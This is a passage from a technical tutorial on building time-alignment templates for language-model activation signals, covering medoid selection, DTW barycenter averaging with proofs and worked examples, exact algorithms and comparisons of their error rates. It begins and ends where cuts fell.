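| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The difference between the two kinds of model on Codeforces persisted under four forms of length correction, although its size varied.

Rescaling to relative progress would not have solved this problem in general, because it moves the effect of length from directness to the distance between neighbouring points. If an analyst samples the same random walk at n evenly spaced points, its directness is about 1/√n, whatever its length T. But the distance between neighbouring points is about √(T/n), so a response four times as long appears to move twice as far at each step.

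A token budget can make a response appear to contain a breakthrough. Bulut gave 89 MATH problems to two small models and took one response from each model to each problem, 178 in all. He cut each response at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and let the model continue from each cut with up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. The first cut from which at least three quarters of the continuations succeed, with the same true of the next cut, looks like a breakthrough. To test whether the token budget explains it, he also had the model start from scratch with the same total number of tokens.

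Only 1 of the 178 combinations had a breakthrough that restarting could not explain, or about 1 in 94 if we fairly exclude the 84 that Bulut classed as unsolved. In some early cases, raising the budget for continuations to 4,096 tokens let the model solve the problem from a 16-token opening, which moved the "breakthrough" almost to the start. Aligning responses at breakthroughs would therefore mostly align them by how much work still fits in the budget. The reasoning before the cut did have some value, since continuing succeeded more often than restarting in all nine cases with an exactly matched budget.

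Bulut found the same issue with problem difficulty as He and colleagues. Bulut first predicted whether a response would be correct from how often the model's other attempts at that problem succeeded, without reading the response. On 192,315 public responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, this gave an AUROC of 0.873. On another public set, a probe on the first four tokens of each response reached an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but only 0.496 within a problem, and the within-problem AUROC stayed at chance at every point he tested up to token 512.

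He explains the gap by splitting the pairs of correct and incorrect responses that AUROC compares:

AUROC(all) = λ · AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between problems)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both responses answer the same problem. With one response per problem, λ = 0, so even a perfect score can't show that the probe distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. In a later check, a probe trained to ignore differences between problems scored 0.556 at token 32, so there may be some information about the individual attempt, but it is weak on average.

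Building a template from responses to a single prompt holds difficulty fixed, but length still varies. Length can still be correlated with correctness, as it was in the two problems where the incorrect responses were short.

### Current practice in language-model studies

Templates built with DTW are rare in work on language-model activations. As of October 2026, no published study appears to build one from the activation trajectories of sampled responses. The studies above use token positions, relative progress or steps instead.

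DTW is easier to find in studies that compare a model's text with a reference. *FinChain* (2025) uses it to match the steps of a model's financial reasoning to those of a reference solution by comparing sentence embeddings. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) similarly compares a model's reasoning with expert maths solutions, but uses Smith–Waterman alignment, which looks for the best-matching stretches and can leave other steps unmatched. In *DRIFTLENS*, the reference is one response the same model wrote without access to stored information about the user.

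Other work uses DTW to match two sequences as part of a larger procedure. *DWA-KD* (2026) uses a smoothed version to train one language model to imitate another with a different tokenizer. In their robot study, Grant and colleagues used DTW on the gripper's path to decide which source activations to inject at each destination step. Matching by a simpler landmark, the phase of the gripper's movement, gave similar results (83.3%, against 88.9% with DTW and 0% without injection).

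*Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to computing a template from sampled responses. The method computes one barycenter from the activations of a model's correct responses to a prompt and another from those of its incorrect responses. During training, it uses a response's distance from the barycenter to identify unusual reasoning and adjust how much credit each token receives.

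Their method uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another. Matching token i of a response of length L to position j of a barycenter of length M costs

(1 − α) ‖hᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 2α ( (i − 1)/(L − 1) − (j − 1)/(M − 1) )²

where hᵢ and xⱼ are the two activations and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to position. Relative progress is thus a preference rather than a fixed rule. Matching a token at 20% to a position at 60% adds 0.32α, which a close match between the activations can outweigh. Unlike DTW, the method can also split one token's weight among several positions and match tokens out of order.

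To check whether positions on the barycenter correspond to stages of reasoning, Yu and colleagues had a language model divide the responses into stages and label every token. They then linked positions to stages with one response left out, and used the barycenter to predict that response's labels. Activations and position together predicted the labels better than either alone, and the predictions improved as they sampled more responses.

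## Picking one response as the template

The simplest template that uses the signal itself is one of the responses. The analyst aligns all the others to it with DTW and uses its tokens as the common time axis. The usual choice is the medoid, the response with the smallest total distance to the others. Finding it requires computing the distance between every pair of responses.

For example, response A = (0, 1, 0) has one jump, B = (0, 2, 0) has one jump of twice the height, and C = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) has two jumps. DTW pairs the jumps in A and B, which gives a distance of (1 − 2)² = 1. It can pair A's jump with one of C's and match C's other jump to a zero, which also gives a distance of 1. B and C differ in both the height and the number of jumps, so the distance between them is 2.

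| | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

A is the medoid, although as a template it has room for only one of C's two jumps.

The table uses squared DTW distances, as does the barycenter's objective F. Plain distances would also select A, but the two can disagree. For five one-token responses with the values 0, 0, 0, 4 and 10, the value 0 has the smallest total plain distance (14, against 18 for the value 4), but 4 has the smallest total squared distance (84, against 116 for 0). Squaring gives the outlying 10 more weight, so plain distances are safer when a few responses are very unusual.

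### How far the medoid can be from the best template

A sequence outside the group can have a smaller total distance than the medoid. For A, B and C, the sequence (0, 4/3, 0, 1/3, 0) has a total of 4/3, while A has a total of 2. But if the distance d is a metric, the medoid's total is at most twice the smallest possible. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly.

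To prove the bound, let z be any sequence and let T(z) be its total distance to the N responses. For each response xᵢ, the triangle inequality gives

Σⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ [ d(xᵢ, z) + d(z, xⱼ) ] = N · d(xᵢ, z) + T(z)

We then average both sides over all N responses. The average of N · d(xᵢ, z) is T(z), so the average total is at most 2T(z). The medoid has the smallest total, so its total is also at most 2T(z). Since z can be any sequence, this bound holds when z is the best possible template.

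The proof bounds the average over all responses, so a randomly picked response meets the same bound on average. Counting each response's distance to itself as zero tightens the factor to 2 − 2/N. A group reaches this limit if, for example, every response is at distance 1 from z and distance 2 from every other response. With squared distances, the same argument gives a factor of 4.

DTW breaks the triangle inequality, so none of these bounds carries over to it. Consider three signals:

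- P = (0, 0, 0), which stays flat
- Q = (0, 1, 0), which jumps for one token
- R, which starts at 0, stays at 1 for 100 tokens and returns to 0

DTW matches Q's single jump to R's whole plateau, so the distance from Q to R is 0. The distance from P to Q is 1. If DTW satisfied the triangle inequality, the distance from P to R would be at most 1, but it is √100 = 10 because each of R's 100 high tokens has to match a zero in P. In a group of only P and R, either response is a medoid with a total distance of 10, while Q would have a total of 1. The ratio of these totals grows without limit as the plateau gets longer. A band reduces the problem because it rules out such extreme matches.

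Biologists use a similar approach to align groups of DNA or protein sequences. The centre-star method, which Dan Gusfield published in 1993, picks the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others and aligns the rest to it one at a time. If an alignment adds a gap to the central sequence, the gap stays for all later alignments. The common axis can therefore grow to hold extra material, whereas a fixed-length DTW template has to map that material onto its existing tokens.

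Gusfield's guarantee is that the finished alignment's cost, summed over all pairs of sequences, is at most 2 − 2/N times the lowest possible. The proof again uses the centre, since the cost of aligning two sequences through it is at most the sum of their distances to it. This requires substitution and gap costs that satisfy the triangle inequality. DTW's squared difference violates it even for single numbers, since the squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared differences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

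### Medoids of sampled outputs

Several studies from 2026 use medoids to pick a representative from many outputs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of whether a central output is better than an arbitrary one, in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*. They sampled 18 programs for each programming task and ran them on the same automatically generated inputs. They measured the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their results differed. They then split the programs into two clusters and returned the medoid of the larger one.

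They also tried the medoid of all 18 programs, without clusters. With GPT-4.1-nano on 511 tasks, the results were:

| Program returned | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| A single sample | 47.4% |
| Medoid of all 18 | 53.4% |
| Medoid of the larger cluster | 54.4% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing a central program. The clusters added about five tasks, which may be due to chance, since repeated runs on another set of tasks differed by up to 0.9 points. The full method scored 0.5 to 13.5 points higher than a single answer across all the models and sampling methods in the study.

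A central output is typical, but it may not be good. He, Wang and colleagues warn that their method can confidently return a wrong program when most candidates share a misconception. With GPT-4.1-nano on the other set of tasks, a language model that graded each candidate chose better than the cluster method (50.9% against 46.4%), but the methods were about equal with two stronger models. This weakness matters less for a template, which is meant to be typical whether or not it is correct.

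*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal et al., 2026) uses medoids to estimate how uncertain a model is. The method samples short answers to a question, typically ten, and converts each answer, together with the question, into a sentence embedding. K-medoids, a clustering method that represents each cluster by one of its members, then groups the answers by meaning. If the answers spread over many groups, the model is probably uncertain. The method also rejects any grouping in which a cluster's answers are, on average, too far from its medoid. The same check is useful for a template, because even a very scattered group of responses has a medoid.

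These two studies compare whole outputs, so their distances contain no information about timing. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to aligning responses because it compares ordered sequences of different lengths. It builds test tasks for AI agents from lists of tool calls, such as searching for a flight and then booking it. A simple statistical model trained on a language model's judgements generates 2,000 lists of up to 15 calls, and k-medoids selects 50 or 114 of them, depending on the test.

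The distance is a weighted edit distance, the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one list into another. Replacing a tool with one of similar function has weight 0.33, replacing it with another of the same type (for example, both only read data) has weight 0.66, and any other replacement has weight 1, as does any insertion or deletion. When every edit had weight 1, the clusters mixed lists that differed in important ways, and the same can happen with responses.

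Keren and colleagues also have a language model check each medoid for plausibility. If a medoid fails, they replace it with the next-closest member of its cluster. An analyst building a template could likewise use the response with the next-smallest total distance if the medoid is garbled or cut off by the token limit.

### Gains and costs of a real response

An analyst who finds a peak at token 40 of the medoid can read what the model was writing there. Raveendran and colleagues chose medoids partly because an average of several embeddings may not correspond to any real answer. A medoid also keeps the timing of a real response, so if its refusal comes 30 tokens before its safety warning, the model actually wrote them that far apart. When the template consists of full activation vectors, each vector is a state the model was actually in.

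But the medoid also keeps its own noise. Suppose the responses are already aligned and each is the same signal plus independent noise. Averaging 50 of them divides the noise's standard deviation by about 7 (√50), while the medoid has nearly all the noise of a single response. The medoid's total squared distance to the group is then about twice that of the average. DTW may also match noise in the other responses to noise in the medoid, which is one source of template bias.

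A medoid template also includes whatever is unusual about that response. If the medoid contains an odd digression, the digression stays on the time axis, and some part of every other response has to be matched to it.

Resampling can change the medoid completely. If two more responses identical to C join the group of A, B and C, A's total rises to 4 while C's stays at 3. C then replaces A as the template, which goes from three tokens and one jump to five tokens and two jumps. To check for this, the analyst can repeatedly sample the group with replacement and recompute the medoid each time. This needs no new DTW runs, because the original table already contains all the distances. If the same response is the medoid in most draws, the choice is fairly stable. If the draws are split among twenty responses, the choice between them is close to arbitrary, even though their signals may look quite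 different.

Finding the medoid requires aligning every pair of responses, so the number of alignments grows with the square of the group size and reaches 124,750 for 500 responses. Groups of 20 or 30 responses need only modest compute. The medoid is also a common starting point for DTW barycenter averaging.

### Finding the medoid with fewer alignments

The analyst can reduce the number of alignments by estimating each response's average distance to the group from a random subset of m reference responses. This takes about N × m alignments for the whole group. For 500 responses and 40 references, that is 20,000 alignments, about a sixth of the number needed to compare all pairs.

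The standard error of each estimate is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of references. If a response's distances have a standard deviation equal to 20% of their mean, 40 references give a standard error of about 3% of the mean. That is precise enough to rule out unusual responses, but not to separate candidates whose averages differ by 1%. Choosing the wrong one of two such candidates adds only about 1% to the total distance.

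The analyst can save more effort by dropping poor candidates early. For 500 responses, the search could go as follows:

1. Align all 500 responses to 10 random references and keep the half with the smallest averages.
2. Double the number of references, align the remaining candidates to the new ones, and again keep the better half.
3. Repeat until 8 candidates remain, then align them to the whole group and pick the best.

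This takes about 19,000 alignments, and the final comparison is exact. An early round can still drop the true medoid by chance. Each round should compare all candidates with the same references, because a reference far from everything then raises all the averages by a similar amount and barely affects the ranking.

Some exact methods save work by using the triangle inequality to rule out candidates. If the analyst knows response i's total S(i), then in a metric another response j must have a total of at least S(i) − N · d(i, j). This bound is unsafe with DTW, which can violate the triangle inequality. For the signals P, Q and R above, P has a total of 11 and is at distance 1 from Q, so the bound puts Q's total at 11 − 3 = 8 or more, but Q is the medoid, with a total of 1.

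### Random, median-length and most likely responses

Picking a random response requires no search. In the example, a random choice gives an average total of (2 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 2.67, compared with 2 for the medoid. The difference is larger in groups with a few very unusual responses, since a random choice may be one of them. But repeating the analysis with several random templates takes little work.

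Choosing a response of median length avoids an unusually short or long time axis and requires only counting tokens. But length is a poor guide to content. In a group where most responses comply with a request, the one with the median length could be a refusal. This method also can't distinguish between A and B in the example, since both have three tokens.

Another option is to fit a statistical model to the group and choose the response with the highest probability under that model. Kumra and Sahin (2018), in *Collaborative Robot Learning from Demonstrations using Hidden Markov Model State Distribution*, did this to teach a robot. After a person guided the robot's arms through a task three times, Kumra and Sahin fitted a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence as moves between unobserved states. They used the most probable demonstration as the reference for DTW. The robot learned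 both tasks, stacking a cup and moving a block, but they didn't try any other reference, so the result doesn't show whether the choice mattered.

A language model already provides a probability for each response, the product of its token probabilities. This product strongly favours short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and one of 200 tokens about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Averaging the log probability over the tokens removes this effect but may still favour formulaic text. This average also measures how predictable the words are, which may have little to do with whether the activations are typical.

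### References from outside the group

The template can also come from outside the group, for example from an expert's solution or another model's response. Such a template can't contain the noise of any one response in the group. The analyst can also use it for several groups, which puts them all on the same time axis. To get an activation template, the analyst feeds the reference text through the model under study and records its activations.

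*LASAR* (2026) uses outside references of this kind to train a recommendation model that reasons in vectors instead of words. It feeds a written chain of reasoning through the model once and stores the final-layer activation at the end of each segment. These activations stay fixed, and training pulls each of the model's reasoning vectors towards the stored activation in the same position. There is one vector per segment, so the method doesn't need to search for an alignment.

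*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a rigid mapping is too restrictive when it simply divides the text into equal parts. But if each vector can match any position in the text, the matches may ignore the order of the reasoning. The paper therefore penalizes matches that are far from the expected position, starting with a strong penalty and gradually reducing it to zero during training.

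An outside reference may also contain steps that no response takes. Mathematicians can solve the same problem in different ways, so *The Shape of Reasoning* uses several expert solutions for each of its problems, which come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The paper scores each alignment by the average similarity of the matched steps, then tests which properties of a model's trace predict the score. On average across eight models, features of the geometric shape of the step embeddings explained 24% of the variation in the score, while features of a graph built from the same embeddings explained 6%. Adjusting for the number of features lowered these figures to 11% and 3%.

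These results measure closeness to an expert's solution, which is only a proxy for good reasoning. The paper also describes two versions of the alignment, which can match different steps in the same trace. The version in the main text can ignore unmatched steps at either end, while the appendix pseudo-code penalizes every skipped step.

In *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026) aligned activations to an outside reference and compared the result with answer correctness. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to do its first ten reasoning steps as vectors and then continue in words. For each problem, the reference was a full chain of reasoning written by a second version of the model. They fed this text through the vector-reasoning model, so both sets of activations came from the same network.

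The alignment matches each of the ten activations to a token of the reference, keeps them in order, and minimises the total cosine distance. Unlike standard DTW, it can skip reference tokens without penalty and can start and end anywhere in the reference. The table shows how far through the reference the last activation was matched, on average.

| Problems | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
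| GSM8K | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| MATH500 | 81.0% | 70.9% |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 89.2% | 85.2% |

The alignment itself forces the positions to increase, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so the high percentages are not evidence that the model had done most of the reasoning in ten steps. If someone picked ten positions in a text at random and sorted them, the last would fall 10/11, or 91%, of the way through on average.

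The difference between correct and incorrect answers is more informative, because both were aligned with the same method. Across all 2,119 problems, a one-standard-deviation increase in the final position was associated with 31% higher odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 21% to 45%). The analysis controlled for which of the three sets a problem came from but not for the difficulty of individual problems, which could explain some of the difference, for instance if easier problems have shorter reference texts that are easier to match to the end.

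## DTW barycenter averaging step by step

Averaging would remove most of the noise that a medoid template keeps, but it needs a common time axis, which the template is meant to provide. DTW barycenter averaging (DBA) solves this by starting with a rough template, aligning every response to it, and averaging the aligned responses to get the next template. The method comes from time-series analysis, and the experiments described here used heartbeats, sensor readings, outlines of shapes and simulated series, so their results may not carry over to language-model activations.

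### Averaging in pairs

Before DBA, the main method was to average two sequences at a time. The analyst aligns two responses, averages the matched values along the warping path, puts the result back into the group and repeats this until one sequence is left. Prioritized shape averaging, for example, averages the two most similar sequences first.

The result depends on the order. Take three responses:

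- X = (0, 3, 0)
- Y = (0, 3, 0, 2.5, 0)
- Z = (0, 2.5, 0, 3, 0)

If the analyst averages X and Y first, DTW matches X's peak to Y's first peak, and the result is (0, 3, 0, 1.25, 0). Adding Z with a third of the weight gives (0, 2.83, 0, 1.83, 0). Averaging X and Z first and then adding Y gives (0, 1.83, 0, 2.83, 0). The larger peak comes first in one result and second in the other, although both average the same three responses.

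Pairwise averaging also tends to produce a longer sequence with every merge, because an average along a warping path has as many values as the path. Schultz and Jain point out that pairwise methods usually shorten the result afterwards, which can move it far from a good template.

To measure how much pairwise averaging loses, Brill and colleagues compared the average along the best warping path with the exact barycenter for 27,000 pairs of series from 27 benchmark datasets. The path average's objective F (the sum of squared DTW distances) was, on average, 68% above the minimum. Even with the exact mean at every merge, prioritized shape averaging did worst of the five methods they tried on groups of 5 to 20 series. Its error grew with group size, while the other methods' errors shrank. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from joining sequences pair by pair.

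In *A global averaging method for dynamic time warping, with applications to clustering*, Petitjean, Ketterlin and Gançarski (2011) aligned all the sequences to one template and updated the whole template at once. They wanted an average for k-means clustering, which recomputes each cluster's average in every round. Schultz and Jain credit them with a sound and fully detailed version of the repeated alignment that speech researchers already used.

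### The algorithm

DBA has five steps:

1. Choose a starting template z, for example the medoid.
2. Align every response to z with DTW, which gives one warping path per response.
3. For each template position u, collect all the values that the paths match to u.
4. Replace z(u) with the mean of those values.
5. Return to step 2 with the new template, and stop when F no longer falls or after a set number of rounds.

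If the paths match n(u) values to position u, the update is

z′(u) = (1 / n(u)) · Σᵢ Σ xᵢ(v)

where the inner sum covers every token v of response i that the path matches to u. For activation vectors the formula is the same, with a mean of vectors in place of a mean of numbers.

Each matched value counts once, so a response with ten tokens matched to a position has ten times the weight there of a response with one. Averaging within each response first would give every response equal weight, but the new template would then no longer minimise the cost along the paths, and the proof below would not apply.

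The order of the responses doesn't matter, because they all enter the same mean. According to the RDocumentation manual for an R version of the algorithm, the same starting point should always lead to the same result, even if the user reorders the series.

### Why the objective can't rise

Let P be a choice of one warping path for each response, and let C(z, P) be the total squared difference along those paths. DTW finds the path with the smallest total squared difference for each response, so F(z) is the minimum of C(z, P) over all choices of P.

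**Averaging.** Keep the paths fixed. Suppose they match the values v₁, …, vₙ to a position where the template has the value μ, and let m be the mean of those values. Then

Σₖ (μ − vₖ)² = Σₖ (m − vₖ)² + n(μ − m)²

The last term can't be negative, so replacing μ with m lowers the cost at this position by n(μ − m)², or leaves it unchanged if μ is already the mean. The same holds at every position, so C(z′, P) ≤ C(z, P).

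The **alignment** step keeps the new template z′ fixed and uses DTW to find the paths P′ that minimize C. The old paths P are still allowed, so C(z′, P′) ≤ C(z′, P).

Together, these give

F(z′) = C(z′, P′) ≤ C(z′, P) ≤ C(z, P) = F(z)

The averaging step uses the mean because the mean minimizes the sum of squared differences. Other distances may need a different update, though *Barycentre Averaging for the Move-Split-Merge Time Series Distance* keeps the same general loop.

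Schultz and Jain also proved that DBA stops after a finite number of rounds. There are only finitely many choices of P, and each has exactly one average. F falls in every round until DBA stops, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier choice.

DBA usually ends at a local optimum, a template that no small change can improve. The proof doesn't guarantee that this is the best template. For each choice of paths P, C(z, P) is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at the average along those paths, and F(z) is the height of the lowest bowl at z. DBA moves to the bottom of the current bowl, then checks whether another bowl is lower at that point. If none is, it stops, even if another bowl is much deeper elsewhere.

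### One update by hand

Take the responses x₁ = (1, 2, 3, 4) and x₂ = (1, 2, 4, 5), and start with x₁ as the template. Its distance to itself is 0. The DTW grid for the template and x₂ is:

| | x₂(1) = 1 | x₂(2) = 2 | x₂(3) = 4 | x₂(4) = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z(1) = 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 26 |
| z(2) = 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| z(3) = 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| z(4) = 4 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom-right cell shows that F is 2. Three paths have this cost. They all match the first two positions to 1 and 2, but they differ at positions 3 and 4:

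| Position 3 matched to | Position 4 matched to | New template | New F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | (1, 2, 3.5, 4.5) | 1 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | (1, 2, 3.5, 4.33) | 1.06 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | (1, 2, 2.5, 4.33) | 1.17 |

The top row is the diagonal path. Position 3 receives 3 from x₁ and 4 from x₂, and position 4 receives 4 and 5, so the means are 3.5 and 4.5. The new template differs from each response by 0.5 at two positions, so each response contributes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to F, and F is 1.

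In the bottom row, position 3 receives 3 and 2, with a mean of 2.5, and position 4 receives 4, 4 and 5, with a mean of 4.33. The new distance to x₁ is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36. The distance to x₂ is 0.81, from matching 2.5 to 2 (0.25), 4.33 to 4 (0.11) and 4.33 to 5 (0.44). F is therefore 7/6, or about 1.17.

The middle row illustrates both parts of the proof. Averaging lowers the cost from 2 to 1.17. DTW then drops the match between 4.33 and x₂'s 4, which is no longer needed, lowering the cost to 1.06. The next average is (1, 2, 3.5, 4.5), the same template as in the top row.

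But DBA can't get there from the bottom row. Realigning (1, 2, 2.5, 4.33) gives the same paths as before, so the template doesn't change and F stays at 7/6.

No template of any length has an F below 1. The last template position always receives the final values of both responses, 4 and 5, which adds at least 0.5 to F. Any position that receives x₁'s 3 also receives a value from x₂, and the closest ones are 2 and 4, so this adds at least another 0.5. (If the last position also receives the 3, it adds at least 2 on its own.) The choice between equally good paths in the first round can therefore leave DBA permanently 17% above the optimum.

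### Ties and near-ties

Software usually breaks ties with a fixed rule, such as preferring diagonal steps. This makes the result repeatable, but the rule itself is arbitrary.

Exact ties are rare when a signal can take any value, but near-ties cause the same problem. If the template's third value were 3.01 instead of 3, DTW would choose the diagonal path, and if it were 2.99, DTW would choose the path that matches position 3 to 2. A difference of 0.02 in one value therefore determines which of two quite different templates DBA finds.

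Ties are more common in signals with few distinct values, such as labels or rounded scores, and in signals with long flat stretches. In a simulated dataset with many plateaus, Brill and colleagues found a unique barycenter for only 0.5% of pairs, compared with all or nearly all pairs in many of the other datasets. The plateau pairs had about eight barycenters on average. These results include only barycenters without repeated values.

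A tie can even stop DBA at a template that is not a local optimum. Suppose the responses are (0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) and the starting template is (0, 1, 2). DTW can match the template's middle value to a 0 or a 2, and either match adds 1 to F. Breaking ties in favor of diagonal steps matches it to 0 in the shorter response and to 2 in the longer one. The mean of these is 1, so the template doesn't change and F stays at 2.

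The template now contains a gradual rise that neither response has. Changing the middle value to 1.1 would lower F to 1.62, and using (0, 2, 2) as the template would lower it to 0. Schultz and Jain's proof shows only that the final template is the average along a set of optimal warping paths. If no other paths are optimal, the template is also a local optimum. To check for this problem, the analyst can add a little noise to the final template and rerun DBA.

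### Choosing the start

In the example with X, Y and Z, each response leads to a different result when DBA starts from it:

| Start | Final template | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | (0.5, 3, 0.5) | 10 |
| Y | (0, 2.83, 0, 1.83, 0) | 5.33 |
| Z | (0, 1.83, 0, 2.83, 0) | 5.33 |

When DBA starts from X, the template has room for only one peak. DTW matches the three peaks of height 3 to that peak and averages the smaller peaks of Y and Z into the ends of the template. The high value of F shows that this template is poor. But we can't use F to choose between the other two templates, which are the same two that pairwise averaging produced. DBA removes the dependence on merging order, but its result still depends on the starting sequence.

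The starting template also affects when events occur on the final template, because DBA averages the values at each position but not their times. With the traces a = (0, 1, 0) and b = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) from the first section, starting from a puts the template's jump at position 2, and starting from b puts it at position 4. To find when the event typically occurs, the analyst has to follow the warping paths back to the tokens in each response.

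Schultz and Jain ran DBA on 24 real datasets, using 30 randomly chosen members of each as starting points. The standard deviation of the final F across starts ranged from under 1% of the average F on some datasets to 30% on one. The choice of start may make almost no difference, but the analyst can't know this without trying several starts.

A sensible starting template is the medoid or, as Schultz and Jain suggest for large groups, the medoid of a random subset. The analyst can also try a few random starts and keep the template with the lowest F. To make this comparison easier, aeon, an open-source Python toolkit for time series, can return the total cost with each template. If several templates have almost the same F but show different patterns, the analyst should report them all, since their F values are too close to justify choosing one.

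Speech researchers have also chosen the starting sequence by length. Anastasopoulos, Chiang and Duong (2016), in *An Unsupervised Probability Model for Speech-to-Translation Alignment of Low-Resource Languages*, matched spoken words to their written translations and used DBA to build a prototype of each word's sound from its recordings. The original method starts from a random sequence, but they picked at random among those of median length to avoid a prototype that was too short or too long.

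### Choosing the length

DBA keeps the length of its starting template. Brill and colleagues tested how much this matters by computing exact barycenters, which can have any length.

On 25 of the 27 datasets, barycenters of two series were shorter on average than the series, by 49% in the most extreme case. For random walks, which change by a random amount at each step, they were 30% shorter on average. Barycenters also became shorter as the group of random walks grew.

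However, making the template too long does little harm. For pairs of random walks, the lowest possible F fell steeply as the template grew towards the best length, then rose very slowly beyond it. Using a template as long as the series themselves had these effects:

| Length of the series | Median increase in F | Average increase | Largest increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 67% |
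| 10 | 0.06% | 2.1% | 119% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 40% |
| 40 | 0.002% | 0.3% | 51% |

In a template that is too short, one position has to represent several different values, as happened with X above. Extra length does less harm, because DTW can match neighbouring positions to the same token, which adds little to the DTW distance. A long starting template is therefore usually better than a short one, even though it makes each alignment slower.

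These tests used pairs of equal length. Model responses can differ in length by a factor of ten, and a template as long as the longest one could follow that response's digressions, so it is worth starting DBA from a few responses of different lengths and checking whether the main pattern appears each time.

### Exact templates

Brill and colleagues' exact algorithm works backwards from the end of the responses. It considers every group of final values that could share the last template position, calculates each group's mean and error, and adds the lowest-error template for the remaining values. It stores the best result for every combination of shortened responses to avoid repeating work.

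For N responses of length n, the table has nᴺ entries, and filling each one can take about nᴺ comparisons. The worst-case number of operations is proportional to n²ᴺ⁺¹ · 2ᴺ · N.

Computing the mean of two series of length 100 took 66 seconds on average, about 100,000 times as long as DBA. Adding a third series of that length would multiply the bound on the running time by 30,000. If the actual running time grew by the same factor, three series would take about 23 days.

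A much faster exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. Bulteau and colleagues showed this by starting from the problem of deciding whether a network contains a given number of points that are all linked to one another. They turned each network into a set of circular strings of zeros and ones. If such a group of points exists, the strings can be rotated so that their ones line up especially well. They then turned this rotation problem into the problem of finding a DTW barycenter, so a fast way to compute barycenters would also solve the network problem quickly.

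The proof also shows that the problem is so hard because of the number of responses, N. It assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that a well-known logic problem takes exponential time. Under this assumption, the exponent of n in the running time has to grow roughly in proportion to N. A better algorithm might reduce the exponent from 2N + 1 to N, for example, but it could not keep the exponent constant as N grows.

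If both the responses and the template may contain only zeros and ones, however, Brill and colleagues can find the best template exactly in a number of operations proportional to N · n³. The template does not need the same value twice in a row, so the only candidates are alternating sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1. They proved that the template needs at most n + 1 values, which leaves 2n + 2 candidates to test.

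This could work for token labels such as "refusing" and "not refusing". For 32 responses of 500 tokens, N · n³ is 4 billion, which a computer can handle. But the template would show only the order of the changes, not how long each state lasts or how many responses share it. If the template is allowed to contain fractions, Bulteau and colleagues' hardness result applies again.

### How close DBA comes to the optimum

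Exact solutions for small cases show how well faster methods work. Brill and colleagues compared DBA with several of them on the 27,000 benchmark pairs and on 10,000 pairs of random walks. The numbers are percentages above the lowest possible F:

| Method | Benchmark pairs, average | Benchmark pairs, worst | Random walks, average | Random walks, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average along the best path | 68% | 1,106% | 211% | 1,239% |
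| DBA | 28% | 437% | 36% | 362% |
| Soft-DTW | 19% | 382% | 23% | 255% |
| Stochastic subgradient | 15% | 214% | 13% | 126% |

Soft-DTW is a smoothed version of DTW, and the stochastic subgradient method updates the template after every response.

DBA clearly improves on averaging along one path, but it found an exact optimum for none of the benchmark pairs and only three pairs of random walks. The comparison favours the other two iterative methods, soft-DTW and the stochastic method. For each pair, Brill and colleagues kept the best of three DBA runs, one for each type of start, but the best of twelve runs for each of the other two, because they also tried four parameter settings. The extra runs may explain some of the difference between DBA's results and theirs.

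The error also grows with the length of the series. On random walks, DBA's average error rose from 16% at length 10 to 53% at length 100, while the stochastic method's rose from 8% to 17%. The template's length caused very little of this error, so DBA must have been stopping at poor local optima. Responses often have several hundred tokens, so the error could be larger still. However, real signals may be easier to align than random walks, which have no shared events to guide the alignment.

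Groups are harder to test than pairs because exact solutions soon become impossible to compute. Brill and colleagues tested groups of up to six random walks, each with only six values. DBA's average error stayed between about 11% and 12%, but its worst error fell from 121% for pairs to 47% for groups of six. Averaging more responses may therefore make very bad results less likely.

Even an exact barycenter can have the wrong shape. In one example, the exact barycenter of two heartbeats had a small kink that neither heartbeat contained. Other researchers had seen a similar kink in a DBA result and criticised the algorithm for it, but the exact solution showed that the kink came from the objective rather than the algorithm. Both heartbeats had a broad valley, but one was lower than the other. The optimal alignment matched the lowest point of the upper valley to several points of the lower one,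 which produced the kink in the average.

When Brill and colleagues moved the upper heartbeat higher, the kink grew. A constant difference in level between responses could have the same effect on an activation signal. Subtracting each response's mean may help, but it also removes real differences in level. With or without this step, a low value of F does not show that a feature of the template exists in the responses, so the analyst has to look for it in the individual signals.

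### Updating after every response

DBA aligns the whole group before it changes the template. Schultz and Jain's stochastic subgradient method aligns one randomly chosen response, moves the template slightly towards it, and continues with another. At each template position, the update is

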